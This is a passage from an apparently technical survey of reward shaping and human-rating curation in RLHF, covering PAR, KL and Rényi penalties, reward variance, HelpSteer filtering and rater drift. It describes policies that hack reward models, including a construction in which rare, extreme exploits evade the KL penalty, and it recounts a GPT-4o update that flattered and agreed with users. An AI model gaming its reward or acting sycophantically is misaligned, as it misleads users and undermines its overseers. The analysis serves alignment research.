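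Bounding the reward is not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted three points to the right. Like PAR, it is bounded between 0 and 1, but its slope at a centred score of zero, where the policy starts, is only about 1/700 of PAR's. Win rates were low early in training, and reward hacking followed later. A plain sigmoid of the raw score, without a reference answer, also did much worse than PAR with a single reference. WARM beat the starting model without a bound, so a bound is not strictly necessary either.

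PAR's curve levels off later than the evidence suggests it should. The estimated preference matched the judge's win rates up to about 0.8 and was less reliable above that. A preference of 0.8 corresponds to a score only 1.4 points above the reference, where the sigmoid still has 64% of its maximum slope. Training therefore continues to reward increases that the reward model can't measure well, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

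The benefit also depends on the model and the algorithm. On a second dataset, PPO with unshaped rewards drove the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B to zero, while PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either type of reward. PAR made less difference with GRPO. Llama3.1-8B ended at about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, but Qwen3-4B-Base ended at 81% with PAR and 84% without it. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to GRPO's lack of a critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict future rewards. GRPO's built-in limit on standardised rewards is another possible reason.

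The only human evidence is 200 comparisons that two of the paper's authors judged. One preferred the PAR-trained model's answer to the reference 70.0% of the time and the other 71.5%, close to the AI judge's 68.5%. This human evaluation did not compare shaping methods.

### The variance theorem behind PAR

Fu and colleagues support their case for bounded rewards with a theorem about the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from a given token to the end of the answer. If every per-token reward is below 1 in absolute value, the return's variance is at most

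1 / (1 − γ)²

This follows from Popoviciu's inequality, since the return lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ).

The condition also depends on the KL penalty, which is part of the per-token reward. For every token except the last, the reward is −β · ln(π/π_ref), and the last token also receives the PAR reward. PAR's own reward is always below 1, but the logarithm is unbounded, so no fixed β guarantees the condition for every possible policy. Fu and colleagues say that β must be small enough. When β is 0.005, a token before the last violates the condition only if the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than e^200. A much smaller difference is enough for the last token. With the same β and a PAR reward of 0.99, its total reward exceeds 1 as soon as the policy gives it less than about 14% of its reference probability.

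The limit is also very loose. At γ = 0.999 it is one million, and as γ approaches 1 it grows without limit. But PAR pays its reward only once, at the end of the answer, and a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. A tighter bound adds up standard deviations:

standard deviation of the return ≤ 0.5 + β · (standard deviation of the discounted sum of log ratios)

If that sum has a standard deviation of 20, β = 0.005 gives a standard deviation of at most 0.6, or a variance of at most 0.36. This bound requires no limit on individual log ratios and still holds when γ = 1.

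Fu and colleagues use their theorem to explain why the critic's loss was smaller and steadier with PAR. A smaller loss alone would not mean better predictions, because shrinking the rewards shrinks the loss too. The stability is better evidence, and the Catch experiment shows that large rewards can ruin an algorithm with a critic.

### Rating noise and reward-model error

Clipping a person's rating and clipping a reward model's score address different problems. Independent rating errors that are zero on average tend to average out over many ratings, but a reward model repeats its mistakes. If it scores any answer that contains a certain phrase eight points too high, scoring more answers won't correct the error.

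Training also makes answers that benefit from such mistakes more common. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains the phrase and receives a reward of 8, while all the others receive 0. With a KL coefficient of 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by e^8, or about 3,000, so it appears in 23% of answers. If a fixed ceiling limits rewards to 2, the multiplier is 7.4 and the phrase appears in 0.07% of answers. The ceiling limits how much the policy can gain from the phrase, although the reward model still scores it too highly. It would also limit the gain from an excellent answer that deserved an 8.

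### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to keep the policy producing familiar answers, where the reward model is more reliable. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that this can fail. They write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. They call X heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, which is true of many distributions with finite variance. If X is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no more useful than that model.

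The construction takes the rare answers with rewards above some high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Since each has a reward above t, together they add at least about c to the average reward. The table shows how far this moves the policy from the starting policy when c = 10. The starting policy produces a reward above t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case. The last column uses the Rényi divergence of order 2, an alternative to KL.

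| Threshold t | New share of answers above t | KL, light tail | KL, heavy tail | Rényi, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

With a heavy tail, the policy can bring the KL penalty towards zero by making its exploits rarer and more extreme. In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are ordinary answers from the starting model, so the average user notices no improvement, yet the average reward has risen by at least 10. With a light tail, extreme answers are so improbable under the starting model that the penalty stays near 10.

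The Rényi divergence gives much more weight to large increases in probability than KL does. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting it keeps the average reward finite for tails that fall like e^(−t^θ), even when θ is below 1 and the tail is heavy. They report that in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Rényi penalties of higher order kept measured and true rewards closer together than KL did. For order 2, the average reward stays finite as long as the variance is finite. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can rise by at most √((e^D − 1) · Var(U)), where D is the divergence and Var(U) is the variance under the starting policy. The 1/t³ tail in the table has finite variance, so this bound applies to it.

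Bounding the reward also prevents this failure, provided the bound applies to each answer. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing only the average reward doesn't solve the problem, because a few enormous scores can still push the squashed average close to its maximum. When each reward lies between 0 and 1, a policy that wants to raise its average by 0.3 through an exploit has to use the exploit in at least 30% of its answers, which people are much more likely to notice. But a weak KL penalty may not prevent the policy from doing this. If the exploit originally appeared in one answer in a million, using it 30% of the time gives a KL divergence of about 3.5. With a coefficient of 0.005, the penalty is about 0.018, far less than the gain of 0.3.

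Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are light-tailed and independent, and V has no maximum, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Independence is a strong requirement, and they give an example showing that it isn't enough for the reward to be right on average at every level of quality. In the example, V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero with a standard deviation of 2 for mediocre answers, those with V between −1 and 1, and is always zero for the rest. Almost all the highest scores go to mediocre answers with large positive errors, so selecting harder for reward brings the average true value back to zero.

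To test whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues sampled 16,000 answers from a version of Llama 2 and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13. These results are reassuring about the models they tested, although they note that a stronger search might find something worse. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the reward hacking that others have seen in RLHF. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the quality of the answer, in which case light tails would not prevent reward hacking.

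They warn against bounding rewards when the extremes are real. For example, a stock-trading system with clipped profits would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The medical-advice example has the same cut-off problem, but here a program searches for the cases that the cut-off hides.

### When rewards vary too little

Bounding rewards reduces the noise in gradient estimates, but it also limits reward variance, which is how much rewards differ between the answers a policy is likely to give. Razin and colleagues show that training needs enough reward variance, because a policy can't learn which answers to favor if they all receive nearly the same reward.

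Their main theorem concerns the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount with very small steps and exact gradients. This time is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the reward variance falls to a thousandth of its original value, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. The theorem applies to both the true and the measured reward, however accurately the reward model ranks answers.

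Squashing can sharply reduce the variance of rewards. Three equally likely answers with centred scores of −1, 0 and 1 have the same variance as three with scores of 4, 5 and 6. After a sigmoid, the variance is about 0.036 for the low-scoring three and 0.000043 for the others, which is about 830 times smaller. The sigmoid keeps the order of the answers in both cases, so their ranking is as accurate as before.

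Razin and colleagues tested this with a language model of 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the true reward. They trained five imperfect reward models on labels from it and made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards while preserving their order. The sixth ranked every pair correctly but had a reward variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the imperfect ones. They normalised all the reward models to the same scale, so the low variance was not simply due to different units.

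The policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. In the first passes, training on one imperfect model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, imperfect models stopped raising the true reward sooner, and it could start to fall.

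High reward variance doesn't guarantee success either. Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models and found that training with the highest-variance model raised its own score the most, but that model was inaccurate and training with it did not produce the best answers.

PAR deliberately slows learning at high scores because Fu and colleagues found that their reward model was unreliable there. If a reward model is still accurate at high scores, the same curve slows training unnecessarily. The right place to level off the reward also depends on the policy. A ceiling of 5 barely affects a weak policy whose answers score between −2 and 2, but a stronger policy whose answers all score above 5 would receive identical rewards and learn nothing.

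## Selecting and cleaning ratings before training

A ceiling on reward-model scores applies only after people have given their ratings. Curation begins earlier, when a company writes instructions for its raters, and ends when it decides which ratings to keep. Of the usual steps, only the choice of scale is meant to limit the size of a rating. The others reduce variance or disagreement, and most can also change the average rating.

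### Instructions and screening

Instructions tell raters what to look for and how to handle difficult cases. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early study of RLHF for text, added about 100 example comparisons to its instructions. Agreement was still low, partly because two similar answers often have no clear winner, and this made it hard to check the raters' work.

Giving all raters the same instructions reduces disagreement, but the choice of instructions also affects the average rating. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that raters were told to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore follow the instructions both times and rank the same two answers in opposite orders.

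Next, the company chooses its raters. A survey, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria. OpenAI's test for InstructGPT used the second. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI looked for at least 75% agreement with its own researchers on both tasks. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, with a target average score of about 6 out of 7, and said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI treated the cut-offs as soft and hired about 40 people.

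OpenAI's screened raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group without a screening test, to see whether the model suited people who had not produced its training data. That group agreed 77.3% of the time. This gives no sign that screening made raters agree more with each other, though it was not an experiment on screening. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, so a typical researcher might have missed a strict 75% cut-off on that task.

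An agreement rate does not show why people disagree. Suppose each rater picks the better answer with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 72.6% when q is about 84%. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on every question 84% of people hold one view and 16% hold the other. Two raters again agree 72.6% of the time. The two cases differ only when people answer the same question twice. Careless raters would match their own earlier answers 72.6% of the time, and people with settled views would always match them.

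Screening raters by agreement can remove careless people, unusual people or both, and it does not always improve the data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that leaving out workers with lower agreement rates did not help.

### The scale and the number of raters

A bounded scale limits the range of ratings and so caps their variance, but people can still disagree within it. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared five-point ratings with pairwise choices. Sixteen university students rated 800 machine translations from German to English, and 14 others chose the better translation in 400 pairs or marked no preference. Both groups saw some items twice.

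The table gives Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The later rows give α after the researchers adjusted or filtered the data.

| Data | Agreement between raters | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Standardised for each rater | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardised, 8 most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
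| Standardised, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise, 5 most self-consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pairwise, most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Neither form was clearly more reliable. People repeated their own pairwise choices somewhat more consistently, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16).

Choosing raters for self-consistency raised agreement far more than removing disputed items did, but it excluded half of one group and nearly two thirds of the other. This method is fairer to minorities than choosing raters who agree with the majority, because it keeps people with unusual but settled views. However, it also keeps people who always prefer the longer answer.

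Collecting several ratings per item reduces the variance of their average without changing the range. To save money, OpenAI usually paid for only one judgement per comparison for InstructGPT. In the summary study, raters agreed with each other 72% of the time, and taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% that the formula above implies if the choices are independent and researchers are as reliable as raters. However, a majority vote discards the dissenting choice, which an average would keep.

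### Adjusting for each rater's habits

Some people rarely give a 5, while others give it to almost every answer. Per-rater standardisation corrects for this by subtracting each person's mean rating from their ratings and dividing by their standard deviation. If a strict rater scores three answers 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient one scores the same answers 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22.

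Standardising each rater's scores removes differences in leniency and spread, so it reduces disagreement without discarding any raters. In the translation study, it raised agreement between raters (α) from 0.23 to 0.28. Like standardising reward-model scores, it sets no fixed limit on the resulting values. It can also mislead when raters see different material. If one rater scored higher because they saw better answers, standardising would erase a real difference in quality. Kreutzer and colleagues note that pairwise choices have no comparable adjustment.

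Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a model to predict the standardised ratings and used its predictions as rewards for a translation system. The system's score rose by more than one point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. An earlier project had failed to learn from 148,000 ratings by users of an e-commerce site, and they suspect that those ratings were unreliable. Both projects used five-point scales, so the feedback bound was the same.

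Standardisation treats a move from 5 to 7 the same as a move from 3 to 5, but raters may not. Yu and colleagues, who collected the two-button and eleven-point ratings of a robot described earlier, designed a method called STEADY for this problem. It sorts one person's ratings into a positive and a negative group as they arrive:

1. Among the first 20 ratings, those above the average are positive and the rest are negative.
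2. Each later rating joins whichever group leaves the two groups further apart. If a rating is plausible for both groups, the method also moves extreme ratings between them to reduce the overlap.
3. The method gives the rating a weight based on its position in its group, and training receives that weight with a plus or minus sign.

STEADY keeps each weight between 0 and 2 by calculating it as a sum and difference of probabilities. However, the published formula can treat a lower rating as stronger praise than a higher one. If positive ratings follow a normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 1.5, and negative ratings average 3, a 9 gets a weight of about 1.75, a 7 gets 0.75 and a 6 gets 0.91.

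To test the method, Yu and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. The environment's total reward for an attempt could range from −50 to 14.

| Alternative | Average advantage of STEADY |
|---|---|
| Two-button feedback | 4.22 |
| Raw ratings minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Ratings split into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
| Ratings split at the average of a 20-rating window | 6.07 |

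The two-button feedback came from a different group of 45 people. The other rows are cleaner comparisons because they all reuse the ratings that STEADY received. Those ratings were already limited to between 0 and 10, so the gain came from interpreting them better. The task was simple and each person rated only 200 short clips, so the experiment does not show how well STEADY works when raters' habits change over weeks.

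### How NVIDIA filtered HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are public and have documented rules. For the first, *HelpSteer* (2023), about 200 people took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. Each answer in the dataset then received one person's ratings.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, used about 1,000 raters, with at least three scoring each answer. Each rater scored two answers to the same prompt, one after the other, from 0 to 4 on five qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. If the first three raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer. Answers had 3.41 raters on average, which implies that about one in five needed the extra two.

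Several rounds of cleaning followed:

- The researchers kept the three ratings closest to each other.
- The vendor removed ratings by people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others.
- The researchers dropped a prompt if the remaining ratings of either answer still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This removed about 10% of the samples.

Over the whole project, about half of all annotations were excluded, and 10,681 prompts with two answers each remained.

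Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's κ. To calculate it, divide the average squared difference between two raters' scores by the average squared difference if the scores were paired at random, then subtract the result from 1. For helpfulness, κ was 0.465 at first. Clearer rules for edge cases and the first rounds of cleaning raised it to 0.706, and dropping disputed prompts raised it to 0.791. If scores had a standard deviation of 1.27 throughout, as in the final dataset, the typical gap between two raters fell from about 1.3 points to 0.8.

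Some of that improvement is automatic. Suppose the first three raters give an answer 4, 4 and 0, and the extra two give it 3 and 0. The rule keeps 4, 4 and 3, so the average is 3.67 instead of 2.2. If the two people who gave a 0 had noticed a dangerous error, the rule has discarded their warning, and the answer looks uncontroversial.

The same rule can produce perfect agreement from deeply divided raters. Suppose 70% of raters give an answer 4 and 30% give it 0. Two random raters agree 58% of the time. If the first three raters disagree, two more are added and the three closest scores are kept, which here are always identical. The final data shows no disagreement, and the 30% who gave a 0 supply only 16% of the final scores. A high κ after filtering is therefore weak evidence that raters agreed beforehand.

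In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied similar rules to 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions. Raters scored the strength of their preference from −3 to 3, with no zero, or entered −100 if neither answer was valid. Including a −100 would distort the average (2, 2 and −100 average to −32), so the researchers removed every comparison with that rating. They also rounded the average preference to a whole number and excluded comparisons that rounded to zero from reward-model training.

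The final κ was 0.890, which the researchers attribute partly to the filtering. The vendors may also have affected the ratings. In the three subsets annotated through Scale AI, preferences clustered around −2 and 2, while in the multilingual subset, from a vendor called Translated, they clustered around zero. Scale AI may have trained its raters to give firmer judgements, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the answers differed less.

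A reward model trained on HelpSteer2, a carefully collected dataset, picked the better answer 88.8% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark. The same starting model scored 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer and 73.9% when trained on HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset about ten times the size of HelpSteer2. But these datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and rating forms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. By 2025, the HelpSteer team had stopped relying on RewardBench because formatting gave away some of its correct answers and the best models scored above 95%.

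### The cost of requiring agreement

The strictest filter keeps an item only if every rater agrees. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A, 30% prefer answer B, and three people judge each such pair. They all choose A with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and all choose B with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The minority view therefore supplies

0.027 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 7.3%

of the labels that remain. With five raters it would supply 1.4%.

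The table compares this filter with other ways of using the three votes. A vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as −1. The last column is the reward gap calculated from the resulting labels with the Bradley–Terry formula.

| Rule | Items kept | Share for B | Variance of an item's label | Inferred reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater only | 100% | 30% | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Average of three | 100% | 30% | 0.28 | 0.85 |
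| Majority of three | 100% | 21.6% | 0.68 | 1.29 |
| Unanimous only | 37% | 7.3% | 0.27 | 2.54 |

Averaging ratings reduces the variance almost as much as requiring unanimity, but it keeps every item and the minority's full share. Requiring unanimity moves the long-run average label from 0.40 to 0.85, and collecting more items does not correct this shift.

Keeping only comparisons on which three raters agree triples the inferred reward gap. If a share p of raters prefers A, the odds of a unanimous vote for A over one for B are p³ to (1 − p)³. Cubing the odds triples their logarithm, which is the reward gap, so a true gap of 3 becomes 9. In RLHF with a fixed KL weight, this has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. Filtering for agreement can therefore widen the range of rewards, which proofs about comparisons assume is limited.

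Averaging ratings gives each group influence in proportion to its size among the raters. OpenAI's researchers pointed out in the InstructGPT paper that this may be wrong for text that mostly affects a minority group, whose preferences might deserve more weight. They also collected only one label per comparison, which made it hard to find the questions on which raters disagreed.

### When disagreement reflects mistakes

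Now suppose that A really is better, that everyone would see this on a careful reading, and that each rater votes for B by mistake 30% of the time. The probabilities in the table are unchanged, but the votes for B are now errors. Requiring unanimity cuts the share of wrong labels from 30% to 7.3%, and the larger reward gap is closer to the truth. Filtering also helps when a few raters click at random, since removing their ratings loses no real opinions.

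Even then, the filter keeps more easy questions than hard ones. Suppose raters err 5% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Keeping only the questions on which all three raters agree cuts the hard questions from 50% of the data to 25%, and 23% of their remaining labels are wrong. In the translation study, raters disagreed most about five-point ratings when the German source was ungrammatical or the translation left something out. A model trained without such cases would have less chance to learn to handle them.

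Occasional mistakes that are equally likely in either direction shrink the measured preference for the better answer but don't reverse it, so a large dataset still ranks the answers correctly without filtering. Filtering matters more when data is scarce, or when careless raters share a habit such as choosing whichever answer appears first.

Raters can differ in taste as well as in understanding, so HelpSteer2 chose its two-point threshold as a compromise between keeping data and removing noise. HelpSteer3-Preference removed items with large disagreement, which it took as a sign that either the task was too subjective or someone had missed something important. It also asked every rater to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, which could help to tell these causes apart. If one rater writes that an answer cites a law that doesn't exist, a colleague can check the claim before anyone discards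 the rating as an outlier. Repeating a few questions, as in the translation study, is another way to tell whether a rater is careless or holds a different view.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about ChatGPT

Fan and colleagues say that systems like ChatGPT curate feedback for consistency, but they cite no source, and OpenAI's documents support only part of the claim.

When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected the data. Human trainers ranked several alternative answers. OpenAI did not mention a numeric limit on feedback or a filter for consistency. The InstructGPT paper describes efforts to make raters more consistent, including the screening test, detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. In a later post about how its systems should behave, OpenAI also described weekly meetings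 to clarify its guidelines for reviewers.

OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters and their instructions carefully. But most of the comparisons were judged by only one rater, so OpenAI couldn't check those judgments against another rater's. Rankings also record only which answers are better, not by how much, so they have no sizes to limit. OpenAI shifted the InstructGPT reward model's scores so that answers written by its raters averaged zero, which sets a neutral point but no maximum.

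For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. It then changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. The survey concerned written policy, and OpenAI did not present it as a way to clean training ratings.

ChatGPT has also learned from bounded feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several training changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and the thumbs data probably added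 to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Thumbs ratings limit how strongly any one user can express a preference, but averaging them does not remove a preference that many users share. OpenAI's standard evaluations and a small test with users had both looked good before the release, but the company began withdrawing the update three days after it.

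## How people's ratings depart from the assumption

Ratings that respect a feedback bound can still be wrong on average, share the same mistakes or change from one week to the next.

### Errors that more ratings don't remove

For the average of n independent ratings with standard deviation σ and bias b, the typical (root-mean-square) error is

√(b² + σ²/n)

The table uses a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible on a five-point scale. The last column shows ratings with no bias but a correlation of 0.05 between every pair, as might happen if all the raters had read the same news story.

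| Ratings | Independent, no bias | Independent, bias of 0.2 | Correlated, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

With a bias of 0.2, increasing the number of ratings from 100 to 10,000 reduces the error by only about 0.02. A weak correlation between raters' errors has much the same effect, because the part of the error they share doesn't average out.

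As in the COACH example, a bias that all answers share doesn't change which one training favours on average. But suppose a plain answer is really better than a confident one by 0.1, and raters add 0.2 for the confident tone. With 25 independent ratings of each, the worse answer gets the higher average rating 64% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this rises to 99%, so collecting more data makes the wrong conclusion more likely.

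### One step, three different ratings

MacGlashan and colleagues, who introduced COACH, tested whether people rate an action by itself or in light of what the learner did before. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

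After each step the dog took, the participant moved a slider that ran from a mild electric shock and scolding at one end to praise and treats at the other. The researchers coded its position from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero. Each participant watched three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the alright route, so all three groups rated the same first step from the same square.

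| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The group with the bad dog differed significantly from each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part.

Every rating satisfies the bound with H_max = 50, but the average rating is positive in one group and negative in the others. If the policy-gradient update used these ratings, it would on average make this step more likely after bad behaviour and less likely otherwise. Clipping the slider to between −1 and 1 would not help, because every rating would keep its sign. No single rating for this step describes all three groups, although FedRLHF assumes one.

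MacGlashan and colleagues argue that it is sensible to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement and punish it once the learner can do better, so the participants weren't necessarily making mistakes. But COACH's reading of feedback as an advantage fits these ratings only partly. A dog that always takes the alright route does no better or worse than usual on the third walk, so its advantage is zero, yet people gave it −18.3. The researchers had programmed the dog's moves in advance, so it hadn't responded to two rounds of feedback, which may have annoyed people.

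Treating such feedback as a fixed score can undo earlier learning. TAMER, an older algorithm, learns to predict the rating for each action and picks the action with the highest prediction. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to teach a robot running TAMER to stay still near a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it moved forward. The single reward was much smaller than the total of the earlier rapid rewards, so it lowered the robot's predicted rating for staying still.

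People also react late, typically by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The robot in these tests chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so a rating could arrive 6 to 24 actions after the one it was about. COACH's real-time version assigns each rating to an earlier moment and spreads it over preceding actions, but it assumes a fixed delay, and people's reaction times vary.

### Changing standards and personal scales

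Ratings can also change when the behaviour and its history stay the same. The robot study by Yu and colleagues took about half an hour and showed every clip twice. Between the two halves of the study, 74 of the 90 participants changed their average rating by more than half a point on the eleven-point scale, or by more than five percentage points with two buttons. Of these, 48 became more generous and 26 stricter.

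Some of these shifts are due to chance. People with two buttons changed about 24% of their answers. If each change had been equally likely in either direction, roughly 30% of these people would have crossed the threshold by chance, but 33 of 45 (73%) did. Under a stricter statistical test, the change was significant for 15 of the 45 people with two buttons and 27 of the 45 with the eleven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that ratings rose because the task looked easy and people expected the robot to do well.

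If a company collects ratings of its old model in the morning and its new model in the afternoon, a drift of half a point could make the new model look half a point better when it is no better. Adding more raters with the same drift would not correct this, but randomly mixing the two models' answers within each session would.

Fatigue is harder to measure. MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback as training went on. Fatigue could explain this, but so could the trainers' belief that a well-behaved learner needs less praise. The robot study also cannot separate fatigue from growing familiarity with the task.

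People also differ in how they use the same scale. All 45 people with the eleven-point scale saw identical clips, but each person's ratings had a significantly different distribution from those of about 37 of the other 44. With two buttons, the figure was about 26. If one person rates all the answers from a particular model, how generously they rate affects that model's score, however many ratings they give.

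*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, provides longer-term evidence. A reward model trained on comparisons of answers collected up to September 2024 agreed with 72.5% of the judgements in the September batch but only 56% to 58% of those in three batches from October to December. A model trained on all four batches agreed with 73% to 75% of the judgements in each, so the early and late judgements were largely compatible. The conversations or answers had probably changed more than the raters' standards. Meta had also kept its rating guidelines nearly constant.

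### What the training data leaves out

A reward model's input normally includes the prompt and the answer but not who judged them, when or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgement but is missing from that input "hidden context". It can be a rater's income, the day of the week, a momentary mistake or the instructions the rater followed.

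The main example is a chatbot that advises American students on university applications. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority but seriously harms the students who need it.

Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% of users who are wealthy and +20 to the 20% who are poorer. The average is +3.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximize average benefit. But 80% of users choose the answer that leaves it out. They would make the same choices if the grant were worth only +2 to poorer students, which would make the average −0.4, so comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the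 order of average benefits from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Numeric ratings can do better if people report their benefits honestly on a common scale, but a tight bound brings the problem back. If the maximum rating is 5, mentioning the grant still gets a positive average, +0.2. If the maximum is 3, the average falls to −0.2. The bound creates the bias in this example because it reduces the minority's recorded benefit without changing the majority's small annoyance.

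When a company pools comparisons from different people, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, with a penalty to keep the scores finite. The resulting ranking can differ from both the majority's choice and the average benefit. Suppose two groups of users value three answers as follows:

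| Group | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% of users | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Average value | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Borda count | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. Training still puts B first, because everyone prefers B to C. If the company had left out C, A would have come first. All values lie between 0 and 10, and every user answers honestly and consistently.

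Hidden context doesn't always cause such errors. If it adds independent noise with the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions pooled comparisons rank answers by their average value. In the grant example, the noise has a different distribution for each answer because income affects how people value one answer much more than the other.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people disagree or judge by different standards. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, and they left out of the training data which instruction applied. On a separate set of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on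 the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range cut this to 13.4% in the better of two versions. That version picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

This method can reveal disagreement but cannot settle it. Scoring answers by their worst plausible value suits harmful requests, which call for caution. In the grant example, this scoring could favour whichever answer avoids the strongest objection, and someone still has to decide whether that is fair.

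### The case for richer models of raters

In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that reinforcement learning researchers should stop treating people as rational judges with some random noise. The Boltzmann model assumes that a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

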